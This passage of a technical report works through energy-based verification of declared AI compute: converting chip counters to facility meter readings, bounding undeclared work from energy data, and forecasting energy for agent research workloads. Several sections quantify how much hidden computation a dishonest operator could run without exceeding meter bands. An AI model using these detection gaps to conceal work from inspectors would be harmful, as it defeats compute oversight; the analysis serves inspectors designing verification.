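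Clock errors matter most for short periods. If the meter's clock is one second off and the chip's power rises by 300 watts when a call begins, the inspector will assign about 300 joules to the wrong period. That is about a fifth of the estimated energy for the worked call to Llama-3.1-8B running alone, but about 0.1% of the energy used over ten minutes at an average of 434 watts.

Very long periods, by contrast, can hide a short job. If a server averages 2.6 kilowatts and a hidden job adds one kilowatt for ten minutes, the job raises the day's energy by less than 0.3%, well within the sensor's error, but raises the energy for those ten minutes by 38%. Comparing periods of several minutes keeps clock errors small and still leaves such a job visible. Many servers have a management controller that can supply readings for the whole machine, although Kocher and colleagues note that it usually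 samples only once every five minutes.

### One day of chip energy, converted

Suppose the energy counters of four H100s in one server show a total of 150 megajoules for a day of agent calls. That is 41.7 kilowatt-hours, or an average of 434 watts per chip. The table converts this to energy at the facility meter.

| Term | Low, kWh | High, kWh | Assumption |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Chips | 39.6 | 43.8 | Counter error of 5% either way |
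| Host processors and memory | 4.8 | 9.6 | 200–400 watts, chosen for illustration |
| Rest of the server | 18.8 | 22.6 | 783–941 watts, from Kocher and colleagues |
| Network | 0 | 7.6 | Negligible for Google, 10% of server energy for Oviedo and colleagues |
| Standby machines | 6.3 | 9.1 | 10–12% of server energy, from the same two studies |
| Cooling and power distribution | 6.3 | 51.9 | PUE of 1.09–1.56 |
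| **Facility meter** | **76** | **145** | |

The calculation omits the factor of 1.08 for uneven demand because the counters ran all day and already include the quiet hours. The PUE values are Google's fleet average and the industry average that *Position* cites.

PUE accounts for most of the range. If the inspector knew that it was 1.09, the high total would fall from 145 to 101 kilowatt-hours. Standby machines could raise the total. An identical idle server would use about 31 kilowatt-hours a day, using the table's low values and the 75 watts per idle chip that Kocher and colleagues measured. If the operator kept one such server for every busy one, the low total would rise from 76 to 102 kilowatt-hours without any change in the agents' log.

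The facility total is 1.8 to 3.5 times the chip energy. If the overhead is divided among calls in proportion to their chip energy, the call in the worked example, which uses 750 to 1,600 joules at the chip, would use about 0.4 to 1.5 watt-hours at the facility meter. Google's factor of 1.72 is just below this range, mainly because its hosts use less energy relative to their chips.

The ratio of facility energy to chip energy changes with demand. If demand fell and the chips used only 20 kilowatt-hours, the rest of the server would still draw about as much power as before. With the other low values unchanged, the facility total would be 51 kilowatt-hours, or 2.6 times the chip energy instead of 1.8. An inspector should therefore count the fixed power for every hour the machines are on, and scale only the rest in proportion to the computation in the log.

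## Inferring operations from measured energy

The conversions so far predict a meter reading from the log. An inspector can also work from the meter reading to estimate how many operations the measured energy could have powered, as Option B of compute accounting requires. The estimate depends on the energy per operation, which varies with choices that the operator makes and a power meter doesn't show.

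### Why one reading fits many amounts of work

Kimpson and colleagues describe a chip's power with a simple equation:

power = energy per operation × operations per second + overhead

The overhead is the power the chip would draw even if it computed nothing. The energy per operation comes from circuits switching on and off. Each switch uses energy proportional to the circuit's capacitance and the square of the voltage. Clock speed doesn't directly affect the energy per operation, because a faster clock raises switching power and operations per second by the same factor. But a faster clock can raise it indirectly, because chips need a higher voltage to run at higher speeds.

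The meter measures the left side of the equation, and all three quantities on the right are unknown. Suppose a chip draws 300 watts, of which 80 are overhead. The other 220 watts could power 200 trillion operations a second at 1.1 picojoules each, or 100 trillion at 2.2 picojoules each. Random measurement noise averages out over a long period, but this ambiguity would remain even with a perfect meter.

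Baker and colleagues suggest that an energy reading may only give the inspector a "menu of options", such as one number of operations if the chip was training a model and another if it was serving one. The operator would then have to show the results of one of those options.

An estimate from energy also counts the operations the hardware performed, and recomputation can raise that count well above the declared number. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a training run declared at 10²⁵ operations for which the chips performed 1.5 × 10²⁵. Sometimes more operations use less energy. NVIDIA's software can replace each 32-bit product in a matrix multiplication with nine 16-bit ones, and users can turn this on with a single setting. *Exceeding the Numerical and Performance Characteristics of IEEE-754 SGEMM* (2026) reports that the replacement made large multiplications about 40% more energy-efficient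 on a GB200.

### The energy of an operation on an A100

Kimpson and colleagues measured how much the energy per operation varies by multiplying matrices on an NVIDIA A100. They used square matrices with 2,048 rows, so each multiplication took 2 × 2,048³, or about 17 billion, operations. They repeated the same multiplication for about 1.5 seconds at a time, read the chip's energy counter before and after, and divided the energy used by the number of operations. They did this for 60 combinations of five number formats, six kinds of data and two data locations.

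They varied one factor at a time, held the other two fixed, and compared the settings that used the most and least energy. The table gives the median ratio across these comparisons.

| Factor | Settings | Highest ÷ lowest energy per operation |
|---|---|---:|
| Number format | Five formats, from 32-bit to eight-bit | 13.5 |
| Data values | Six kinds, from all zeros to rapidly changing bits | 1.88 |
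| Data location | On-chip cache or main memory | 1.04 |
| Clock and voltage | Not varied | about 1.5 (assumed) |

Across all 60 combinations, energy ranged from 0.786 to 19.5 picojoules per operation, a factor of 25. With 16-bit numbers, it ranged from 1.10 to 2.19. If an A100 used one megajoule at full load, it could have performed from 5 × 10¹⁶ to 1.3 × 10¹⁸ operations. Knowing that the numbers had 16 bits narrows this to between 4.6 × 10¹⁷ and 9.1 × 10¹⁷, which is still a factor of two.

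Data values affect energy use because a circuit uses energy when its bits change. In *Understanding the Impact of Input Entropy on FPU, CPU, and GPU Power* (2022), power depended less on the values in a matrix than on how much they changed from one row or column to the next. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) cites an earlier A100 measurement in which random values drew 67% more power than fixed ones and ran 4% slower. The random values therefore used about 1.7 times the energy per operation, close to the 1.88 in the table.

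Values can affect running time too. The Olmo-core developers timed one type of matrix multiplication on a newer B300. It took 39% less time when the weights were all zeros than when they were random, and 16% less when the weights had random signs but a fixed magnitude. This is probably because the chip had reached its power limit and could run faster on data that needed less power. But this was a single run, and the developers didn't record power or clock speed.

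**Data location.** The factor of 1.04 applies to large matrix multiplications, which use each number many times after fetching it. Decode reuses numbers much less, especially when the batch is small. In the H100 measurements of Qwen2.5-7B described earlier, a decode step with one request used 2.66 joules for about 15 billion model FLOPs, or 175 picojoules per FLOP. With 256 requests in the batch, it used about 2.4 picojoules per FLOP. An inspector who applied the A100's range for 16-bit numbers to a lightly loaded server would overestimate the model's operations by a factor of 80 or more.

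Kimpson and colleagues couldn't set the clock speed on the computing cluster they used, but it stayed between 1,335 and 1,410 megahertz throughout. They assumed that the voltage can vary by about 10% either way, which gives a factor of (1.1/0.9)², or about 1.5.

*GreenLLM* (Liu, Zapater and colleagues, 2025) measured how energy use changes with clock speed by running Qwen3-14B on A100s at 210 to 1,410 megahertz. Energy was highest at the two ends of this range, because a slow chip takes longer and so uses more overhead energy, while a fast one needs a higher voltage. Prefill used the least energy at around 1,000 megahertz and decode at a lower speed. On recorded chat traffic, limiting the clock to about 750 megahertz cut energy by 47% compared with NVIDIA's default setting.

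The slowdown can be very small. In *Energy-Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, Sharma, Vegesna and Zhang (2026) lowered the clocks of H100s that were generating answers and training a model on them. In the best case, the chips used 28% less energy per training token, and throughput fell by 0.4%. Part of the saving came from chips that were waiting for others to finish. Limiting a chip's power has a similar effect. *Towards Energy-Efficient Large Language Model Inference* (2026), a literature review, cites a 23% reduction in inference energy when researchers lowered the power limit on A100s from 250 to 175 watts.

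These savings combine changes in overhead with changes in energy per operation, so they can't directly replace the assumed factor of 1.5. But they show that the same work can use very different amounts of energy under ordinary, legitimate settings.

**Overhead.** The idle A100 drew between 62.9 watts, when the chip was cold and no program had opened it yet, and 96.2 watts, immediately after heavy work. Allowing for a 5% meter error, Kimpson and colleagues widened the range to 59.8 to 101.0 watts. The 41.2-watt difference adds up to about one kilowatt-hour per chip per day.

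### The bound on undeclared work

Kimpson and colleagues then asked how much undeclared work a chip could do without using more energy than the declared work alone could have used. They express the answer as a share of the operations the chip could perform at its peak rate in the declared number format. For an A100 using 16-bit numbers, the peak rate is 312 trillion operations a second, or 2.7 × 10¹⁹ a day.

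Energy sets one limit:

undeclared operations ≤ (declared operations × uncertainty in energy per operation + uncertainty in overhead energy) ÷ lowest energy of an added operation

If the inspector has confirmed the 16-bit format, the uncertainty in energy per operation is 2.19 − 1.10 = 1.09 picojoules. To find the lowest energy of an added operation, the team varied the amount of extra work in ten-second windows and fitted a line to the energy readings. The slope, which excludes power the chip would have drawn anyway, was at least 0.51 picojoules per eight-bit operation.

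Let h be the share of the machine's capacity that the declared work uses. Dividing by the capacity gives

energy limit = 2.14 h + 0.26

Time sets the other limit, because the undeclared work has to fit into whatever time the declared work leaves free. An A100's peak rate for eight-bit numbers is twice its rate for 16-bit ones, so

time limit = 2 × (1 − h)

The bound is the smaller of the two. More declared work raises the energy limit and lowers the time limit, so the worst case is where they meet:

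highest bound = 2 × (2.14 + 0.26) ÷ (2.14 + 2) = 1.16

In the worst case, the meter can't rule out undeclared work equal to 116% of the machine's 16-bit capacity. The figure can exceed 100% because the undeclared work is counted in eight-bit operations, which run faster than the 16-bit operations used to measure capacity.

This is an upper limit that a real chip may not be able to reach. To find a lower limit, Kimpson and colleagues built test runs that included undeclared work and checked whether their total energy would raise an alarm. Runs with up to 0.41 of the machine's capacity in undeclared work did not raise one. The true worst case for this chip and test is therefore between 0.41 and 1.16.

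### Information that narrows the bound

The bound is lower if the inspector knows more than the meter reading and the number format. Each row of the table includes all the conditions in the rows above it.

| Added condition | What changes | Bound | Status |
|---|---|---:|---|
| Trusted meter, and a check that the declared work ran in its declared format | 16-bit range of 1.10–2.19 pJ | 1.16 | Needs a separate method to confirm the work |
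| Clock speed and data location observed | Removes two sources of variation | Not calculated | No deployable method for the clock |
| Declared work re-run on the inspector's hardware at the observed clock speed | Uncertainty falls from 1.09 to 0.05 pJ | 0.34 | Depends on the row above; 0.05 pJ is an assumption |
| Undeclared work resembles the transformer computation that the team measured | Lowest energy of an added operation rises from 0.51 to 2.53 pJ | 0.071 | An assumption about the operator |
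| Chip in use throughout, so its overhead can't be that of a cold chip | Overhead uncertainty falls from 41.2 to 31.3 W | 0.059 | An assumption about the chip's state |

Re-running the work lets the inspector measure the energy of the actual computation on the actual data. That measurement must still hold for the operator's chips. Measurements on three more A100s agreed to within 2–3%, which would give a bound of 0.29 to 0.32. Between chips from different vendors, the gap might be 0.2 picojoules, which would give a bound of about 0.54.

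If the inspector doesn't know the clock speed, re-running the work barely tightens the bound, which stays at about 1, because the operator might have used a different speed from the inspector's. Kimpson and colleagues name three possible ways to establish the speed: the chip could report it in a form the inspector can authenticate, the facility could lock it by policy, or an antenna near the rack could pick it up from the chip's electromagnetic emissions. None of these is ready to use, so the bound an inspector could justify today is much closer to 1.16 than to 0.34.

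The step from 0.34 to 0.071 is the largest in proportion. It comes from assuming that anyone doing undeclared work would want useful results, not from an instrument reading. The figure of 0.51 picojoules per operation is for multiplying zeros, which uses little energy but produces nothing useful. To get a more realistic figure, the team ran a layer of Pythia-6.9B, an open language model, on real text in two configurations, which used 2.54 and 3.21 picojoules per operation. Other useful computations might use less, so an inspector would need separate evidence before applying the 0.071 figure to them.

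A weaker assumption is that undeclared work uses 16-bit numbers, as it probably would if the aim were to train a leading model. This lowers the first bound from 1.16 to 0.66 and the bound with re-running from 0.34 to 0.23.

Once the inspector has re-run the declared work, overhead accounts for about 70% of the remaining uncertainty. A trusted reading of the overhead would cut the final figure from 0.059 to 0.030. An inspector who had already solved the clock problem would gain more from measuring idle power than from measuring the energy of arithmetic more precisely.

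### How far the numbers carry

All these figures come from one chip model, with one driver, on one cluster. Newer chips have faster four-bit arithmetic, which would loosen the time limit, and their energy figures would also differ.

Some of the simplifications make the bound too low. The clock hardly varied in the experiments, so the range of energy per operation is probably too narrow. The readings came from the A100's own counter, and NVIDIA publishes no accuracy figure for it. An inspector would use an external meter, which would add to the uncertainty in overhead.

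Other factors make the bound too high. It assumes that every uncertain quantity takes its worst value at once, and it uses published peak speeds that real software doesn't reach. With the speeds the team measured, the figure of 1.16 would fall to 0.91. The analysis also uses only total energy. Limits on how quickly a chip's power can change, or a declared schedule of work, might let an inspector learn more from the pattern of power over time.

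The largest gap is that Kimpson and colleagues give no bound for a data center, where many chips share power supplies and cooling, because the result would depend on how the operator spreads the work among the chips. If the single-chip bounds did apply to 10,000 A100s, even the tightest would allow undeclared work equal to the capacity of 590 chips, and the 0.34 bound would allow the equivalent of 3,400.

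### Errors when the operator cooperates

Energy and operations correspond much more closely when nothing about the work is in doubt. Liu, Mo and colleagues (2026), in *Joule is FLOP*, predicted the energy of large matrix multiplications and similar programs on NVIDIA's B200. They counted what the chip did, including arithmetic operations and the bytes that moved along each path, and gave each kind of event its own energy:

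energy = background power × time + sum of (event count × energy per event × voltage factor)

The voltage factor follows a curve measured for each part of the chip. The table compares this method with simpler ones on programs not used in the fit.

| Method | Average error | Largest error |
|---|---:|---:|
| Fixed energy per FLOP | 5.9% | 25% |
| Fixed energy per clock cycle | 3.7% | 14% |
| Counted events, each with a fixed energy | 2.3% | 10% |
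| Counted events with voltage curves | 0.95% | 4.0% |
| Full method, including the path data takes through the chip | 0.69% | 2.4% |

Errors on two other NVIDIA chips were around 1%. Using a single value for energy per FLOP gave an average error of 6%, whereas energy per FLOP on the A100 varied twofold for 16-bit numbers alone. The tests held most of the uncertain factors steady. The data always came from the same random distribution, and the chips ran continuously at their power limit, which kept the clock within a narrow band. The researchers also knew exactly which program was running. These results support Baker and colleagues' expectation that one could model a chip's energy efficiency with small errors for any given workload.

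Agents' model calls are harder to predict, though the earlier predictions for Llama-3.1-8B with recorded batch occupancy stayed within 9% of the card's reading.

The B200 study also found that Wattchmen, an existing energy model, overestimated the energy of programs running at the power limit by 21% when it was calibrated at the chip's maximum clock speed. An inspector who re-ran declared work at the wrong clock speed could make a similar error. More efficient software also changes the conversion from energy to operations. For one large matrix multiplication, a program written for the study used 5.6% less energy than the best version in NVIDIA's library, so an inspector would need to recalibrate whenever the operator updated its software.

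## Prediction bands for automated research workloads

Agents that do research may train or test other models, run simulations, or process data. Their token logs don't include this work, so an inspector who wants to predict how much energy it uses also needs a log of these jobs.

### What research agents run

*Athanor* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an unusually complete record of four Claude agents that had 32 chips and 104 hours to turn the raw version of Qwen3-4B, a small open model, into a general assistant. The agents made 8,243 model calls and read 4.5 billion tokens from the cache. Their jobs held the chips for 3,086 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one chip for one hour), or 93% of the time available. Training took 54% of the available time, evaluation took 22%, and sampling, in which the models being trained wrote answers for later training, took 17%.

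Evaluation and sampling also processed tokens, but they used the Qwen models, so their tokens don't appear in the agents' log of Claude calls. The chips spent 39% of the available time running language models whose tokens aren't in that log.

The amount of work done in a GPU-hour also varies. According to their utilization readings, the chips computed for only about 75% of the available time. In reinforcement learning, each step waited for the longest answer in its batch, which left chips nearly idle for 155 GPU-hours. Starting jobs and evaluations took about 90 more GPU-hours.

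Other research runs had very different mixes of tokens and chip time. In *Human-Steered Recursive Improvement in a Month-Long Virtual Cell Research Campaign*, Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) ran agents for 34 days in a contest to predict how human cells respond when researchers suppress particular genes. *AlphaLab* (2026) tested agents on tasks such as forecasting traffic and training small language models, typically with 50 experiments per campaign. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) describes ten weeks of work on neural network designs.

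| Research run | Tokens, including cached | GPU-hours | Tokens per GPU-hour |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Wang and colleagues | 87.5 billion | 2,020 | 43 million |
| Zhou and colleagues | 4.5 billion | 3,086 | 1.5 million |
| *AlphaLab*, one campaign | 75–199 million | 48–192 | 0.4–4 million |
| *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* | Tens of millions | About 2,400 | 4,000–40,000 |

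The *AlphaLab* figures assume that all four of its H100s ran for the stated 12 to 48 hours. The last row is rough because the researchers estimated its token count from their budget. Even so, the highest and lowest ratios differ by at least a factor of a thousand, so an inspector can't estimate the jobs from the token count.

Benchmarks for research agents limit the resources an agent can use. *TasteVal* (2026), which compares the research judgment of AI systems with that of human experts, allows 40 GPU-hours on one H100 within 120 hours. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026) allows ten hours on one A100 and 5 million weighted tokens, counting an output token as two fresh input tokens and a cached token as a tenth of a fresh input token. An agent could therefore reach the token limit with 50 million cached tokens or 2.5 million output tokens, which would use very different amounts of energy.

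### Gaps in the job records

Job records are often incomplete. Before day 27 of the cell-biology campaign, one of the agent systems ran some training jobs itself, and no central log recorded them. Wang and colleagues also estimated the total from the average number of active chips and got 2,146 GPU-hours, 6% more than the logged total.

Their count also leaves out idle time. On average, 3.0 of the eight A100s were active. If that average held for the roughly 30 days the estimate covers, the other five chips were idle for a total of about 3,600 GPU-hours. Kimpson's team measured an idle A100 drawing 63 to 96 watts, so the idle chips would have used about 225 to 345 kilowatt-hours.

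Failed jobs use energy too. *The DynaCell Evaluation Suite for Dynamic 3D Virtual Staining of Live Cells* (2026) includes an audit of 17,506 GPU-hours of model training, of which 10% went to runs that crashed or failed. Another 5,585 GPU-hours went to making predictions with the models. The combined total is a lower bound, because the researchers could no longer query an old log and the audit leaves out jobs that other users submitted.

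In *AlphaLab*, the share of experiments that produced no valid result ranged from 3% to 55%, depending on the task and the model. *Camyla* (2026), an automated system for research on medical images, used 88 GPU-hours per experiment on average. Experiments that beat the baseline stopped early and averaged 65, while unsuccessful ones averaged 130. These averages imply that 22 of the 62 experiments were unsuccessful and used just over half of the GPU-hours, which an inspector who saw only the successful experiments would miss.

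### Tools and simulations

Agents also run tools on ordinary processors. *Towards Understanding, Analyzing, and Optimizing Agentic AI Execution* (Raj, Kundu and colleagues, 2025) timed five kinds of agent on two systems. Searching a 115-gigabyte document collection took 81% to 89% of the total time, and calculating the shapes of large molecules took 85% to 88%. For a programming agent, running commands took 25% to 38% of the time on one system and up to 65% on the other, whose faster AI chip shortened the model calls.

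These are shares of time, and shares of energy may differ because processors can draw much less power than AI chips. In the coding-agent test described earlier, Luo and colleagues measured an average of 333 watts for the server's two main processors, or about 0.2 kilowatt-hours per task. But they drew 340 to 342 watts when the server answered chat requests without tools, so the processors' energy use on that server depended mainly on how long the machine was on, and the tools added little.

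Tool durations in a log are also a poor measure of work. When Raj and colleagues doubled parallel requests from 64 to 128, the average command took 1.5 times as long on one system and 1.9 times as long on the other, because the commands were competing for processor cores. An inspector who multiplied each command's duration by a fixed power would count part of the time spent waiting for cores as work.

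Simulation workloads can include their own model calls. *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (2026) used an agent to improve programs that prompt a language model to write strategies for simulated games. Writing the strategies took 86% to 97% of the evaluation time, and the simulations took much of the rest. Each evaluation used 5,000 to 10,000 tokens, which an inspector would miss if the log covered only the research agent's own calls.

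### Operations in a training job

The training rule mentioned earlier, about 6 FLOPs per parameter for each token, gives the operations in a job:

training FLOPs = 6 × active parameters × training tokens

A model with 4 billion parameters thus needs about 2.4 × 10¹⁰ FLOPs per training token. A job that used H100s for 80 GPU-hours at 40% of their peak 16-bit rate would perform 1.1 × 10²⁰ model FLOPs, enough to train that model on about 4.7 billion tokens. Like the inference rule, this one omits attention, so it undercounts the FLOPs needed to train on long texts.

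Recomputing the entire forward pass raises this count from 6 to 8 FLOPs per parameter and token, an increase of one third. In the example from Scher and Thiergart, a run declared at 10²⁵ operations took 1.5 × 10²⁵. Full recomputation would explain two thirds of that excess, and the operator would have to account for the rest with further repetition.

Because of recomputation, an inspector also can't combine two of Baker and colleagues' compute accounting options for training. Option A assumes the most efficient training, which often includes some recomputation, but the strictest version of Option B rules recomputation out. Baker and colleagues warn that banning it would make training substantially less efficient.

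The rule of 6 also doesn't cover all of reinforcement learning. In *Athanor*, 40% of the available chip time went to GRPO, a method in which a model writes several answers to each problem and then learns from their scores. Writing a token takes 2 FLOPs per parameter and training on it takes 6, so the rule misses a quarter of the FLOPs. Writing tokens tends to use far more energy per operation than training does, so it can account for more than a quarter of the energy.

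### Forecasting a task and reconstructing a log

Before an agent starts a task, nobody knows how many tokens it will use. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) ran eight models four times on each of 500 software bugs. For the same model and bug, the most expensive run typically cost about twice as much as the cheapest, and in extreme cases one run used 30 times as many tokens as another.

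Neither people nor models predicted token use well. Experts had rated how long each bug would take a programmer to fix, but 6.7% of the bugs rated at under 15 minutes used more tokens than the average bug rated at over an hour. When Bai and colleagues asked the models to forecast their own token use, the correlation with actual use was at most 0.39, and every model's forecasts were systematically too low.

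Better instructions reduce average token use but not the variation between repeated runs. In *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026), replacing a full task specification with a plain description raised token use by 30%, while the variation stayed about the same. *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (2026) compared tidy and messy versions of the same code, with ten runs of each task on each version. The effect of tidy code on input tokens ranged from a 47% decrease to a 44% increase, and the researchers warn that a 10% difference on a single task may be noise.

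Large projects vary less from run to run. Five repeats of an *AlphaLab* campaign with the same model used between 74 and 97 million input tokens. Changing the model had a larger effect. On one task, campaigns with three different models used 84, 117 and 195 million.

This variation matters if an operator has to declare its energy use in advance. An inspector reconstructing a past week can ignore it, because the log contains the tokens that each run used. The inspector still has to convert those tokens into energy, and the errors in that conversion don't depend on how predictable the agent was.

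### How errors combine

Independent errors in the estimates for single calls partly cancel in the total, but shared errors, such as a wrong model size or energy per bit, don't. For n calls of similar size,

relative error of the total = √(s² + r²/n)

where s is the shared error and r is the independent error of a single call. The table uses a shared error of 10% and an independent error of 50%.

| Calls | Error of the total |
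|---:|---:|
| 1 | 51% |
| 100 | 11.2% |
| 10,000 | 10.01% |
| 10 million | 10.00% |

After a few hundred calls, almost all of the remaining error is shared across calls, so adding more calls doesn't help. A better coefficient or a measurement of the operator's own model would still reduce the error.

The same formula applies to forecasts. If the largest of four runs uses twice as much computation as the smallest, the standard deviation is roughly a third of the average. For 1,000 unrelated tasks, this variation adds only about 1% to the error of the total. But if the forecaster expects full specifications and the agents get plain descriptions, the forecast could be off by about 30%, however many tasks there are.

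Calls from the same session aren't fully independent, because they share much of their context. If an equation's estimates are too low for calls with long contexts, it will underestimate most of the later calls in a long session. In that case n is closer to the number of sessions than to the number of calls.

Shared errors also multiply when the estimate is a product of several uncertain factors. Suppose the model size and the energy per bit could each be off by a factor of two in either direction. The estimate is off by a factor of four if both are wrong in the same direction, but typically by a factor of about 2.7 if the two errors are unrelated. An inspector who has to allow for a dishonest operator should use four, because the operator could choose the combination that hides the most work.

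### A declared week

Suppose a company declares that in one week its agents made 10 million model calls and launched 1,000 training jobs of 80 GPU-hours each. That is about 17 calls a second and enough training to keep 476 GPUs busy all week.

Dividing the energy totals for the engineer's log by its number of calls gives 2.6 watt-hours per call with EcoLogits and 65 with the cache-aware method of Vartziotis and colleagues. Ten million such calls would use between 26 and 650 megawatt-hours. The jobs take 80,000 GPU-hours, which comes to 56 megawatt-hours if every chip draws 700 watts, the H100's maximum.

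These figures can't simply be added, because they have different boundaries. The per-call estimates include the rest of the server and the facility's overhead, but leave out tools, networks and idle serving capacity. The 56 megawatt-hours cover only the chips. To give the jobs the same boundary as the calls, the inspector can use

job energy = GPU-hours × PUE × (chip power + share of the rest of the server)

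The server figures in the previous section equal 246 to 335 watts per chip if all four chips in the server are working. The chips themselves might draw 146 to 700 watts. The lower figure is the least that Kocher's team recorded in most of its small training runs. With a PUE of 1.2, the value in the cache-aware estimate, the jobs would use 38 to 99 megawatt-hours.

If every tool call led to a ten-second command on one core of a processor like those in Luo's server, the commands would use about 0.2 megawatt-hours. If each command instead kept both of the server's processors fully busy, they would use about 18 megawatt-hours. The bands below leave out the tools' energy, so they apply to a meter that doesn't cover the machines where the tools ran.

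The balance between calls and jobs depends on the kind of research. The declared week has 125 calls per GPU-hour, while the *Athanor* agents made 2.7. At that rate, 80,000 GPU-hours would involve only about 214,000 calls. The calls would use between 0.6 and 14 megawatt-hours, and the jobs would use most of the energy.

### Three bands for the same week

The width of the prediction band depends on what the company discloses. The three bands below are original calculations for this invented week, based on published figures. All three assume that the inspector knows the number of calls and the GPU-hours of the jobs, that the calls resemble those in the engineer's log, and that the PUE is 1.2. The exception is the lowest figure, which uses EcoLogits' own settings.

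With only token totals, the inspector doesn't know which tokens came from the cache or how large the model is. The lowest estimate for the engineer's log is 1.9 watt-hours per call, the low end of the EcoLogits range. The highest is 234 watt-hours per call, which assumes a large model and treats every cached token as fresh. The calls could therefore have used between 19 and 2,340 megawatt-hours in total.

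**Token classes and architecture.** The company now separates cached, fresh and output tokens, and discloses the model's dimensions. Suppose the dimensions match the low estimate of model size for the engineer's log. The inspector still doesn't know the energy needed to read a bit from memory or the batch occupancy, which could be 26 or 96 picojoules and 4 to 64, respectively. Including the repeated reading of the weights, each call would use 8 to 32 watt-hours, for a total of 80 to 320 megawatt-hours. The estimate for the jobs doesn't change, because the call records contain no information about them.

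**Occupancy, hardware and calibration.** The company adds the recorded batch occupancy and the types of chip, and runs sample calls and jobs under supervision. Suppose these tests give 16 watt-hours per call and, for the jobs, an average of 500 watts per chip plus 250 watts for the chip's share of the server. The calls would then use 160 megawatt-hours and the jobs 72, with an error of 10% allowed for each.

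| Record | Calls, MWh | Jobs, MWh | Total, MWh | Highest ÷ lowest |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Token totals only | 19–2,340 | 38–99 | 57–2,440 | 43 |
| Token classes and architecture | 80–320 | 38–99 | 118–419 | 3.6 |
| Occupancy, hardware and calibration added | 144–176 | 65–79 | 209–255 | 1.2 |

The 10% error is plausible but optimistic. It is close to the 9% that Aun and colleagues reached for Llama-3.1-8B with recorded occupancy. *Where Should Agents Live?* (2026) reports an average error of about 10% for an energy model with separate rates for prefill and decode and a known batch size. Both tests used small models and measured only the AI chips. A 26% error in the calls, the largest in Aun's test of a mixture-of-experts model, would widen the last band to between 183 and 281 megawatt-hours.

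The calculation also adds the errors for calls and jobs directly. If these errors were independent, the last band would narrow slightly, to between 214 and 250 megawatt-hours. But some errors affect both estimates. If the inspector didn't know the PUE and had to allow for a range of 1.09 to 1.56, the low end of that band would fall by 9% and the high end would rise by 30%.

Separating the token classes and disclosing the architecture narrows the band the most, because it rules out the possibility that a large model processed every cached token again. Calibration then reduces the uncertainty in the calls and the jobs. The last band is still 46 megawatt-hours wide, and each declared job uses about 72 kilowatt-hours. If the declared work used as little energy as the band allows, the company could run about 640 more jobs of the same size without pushing the meter reading above the band.
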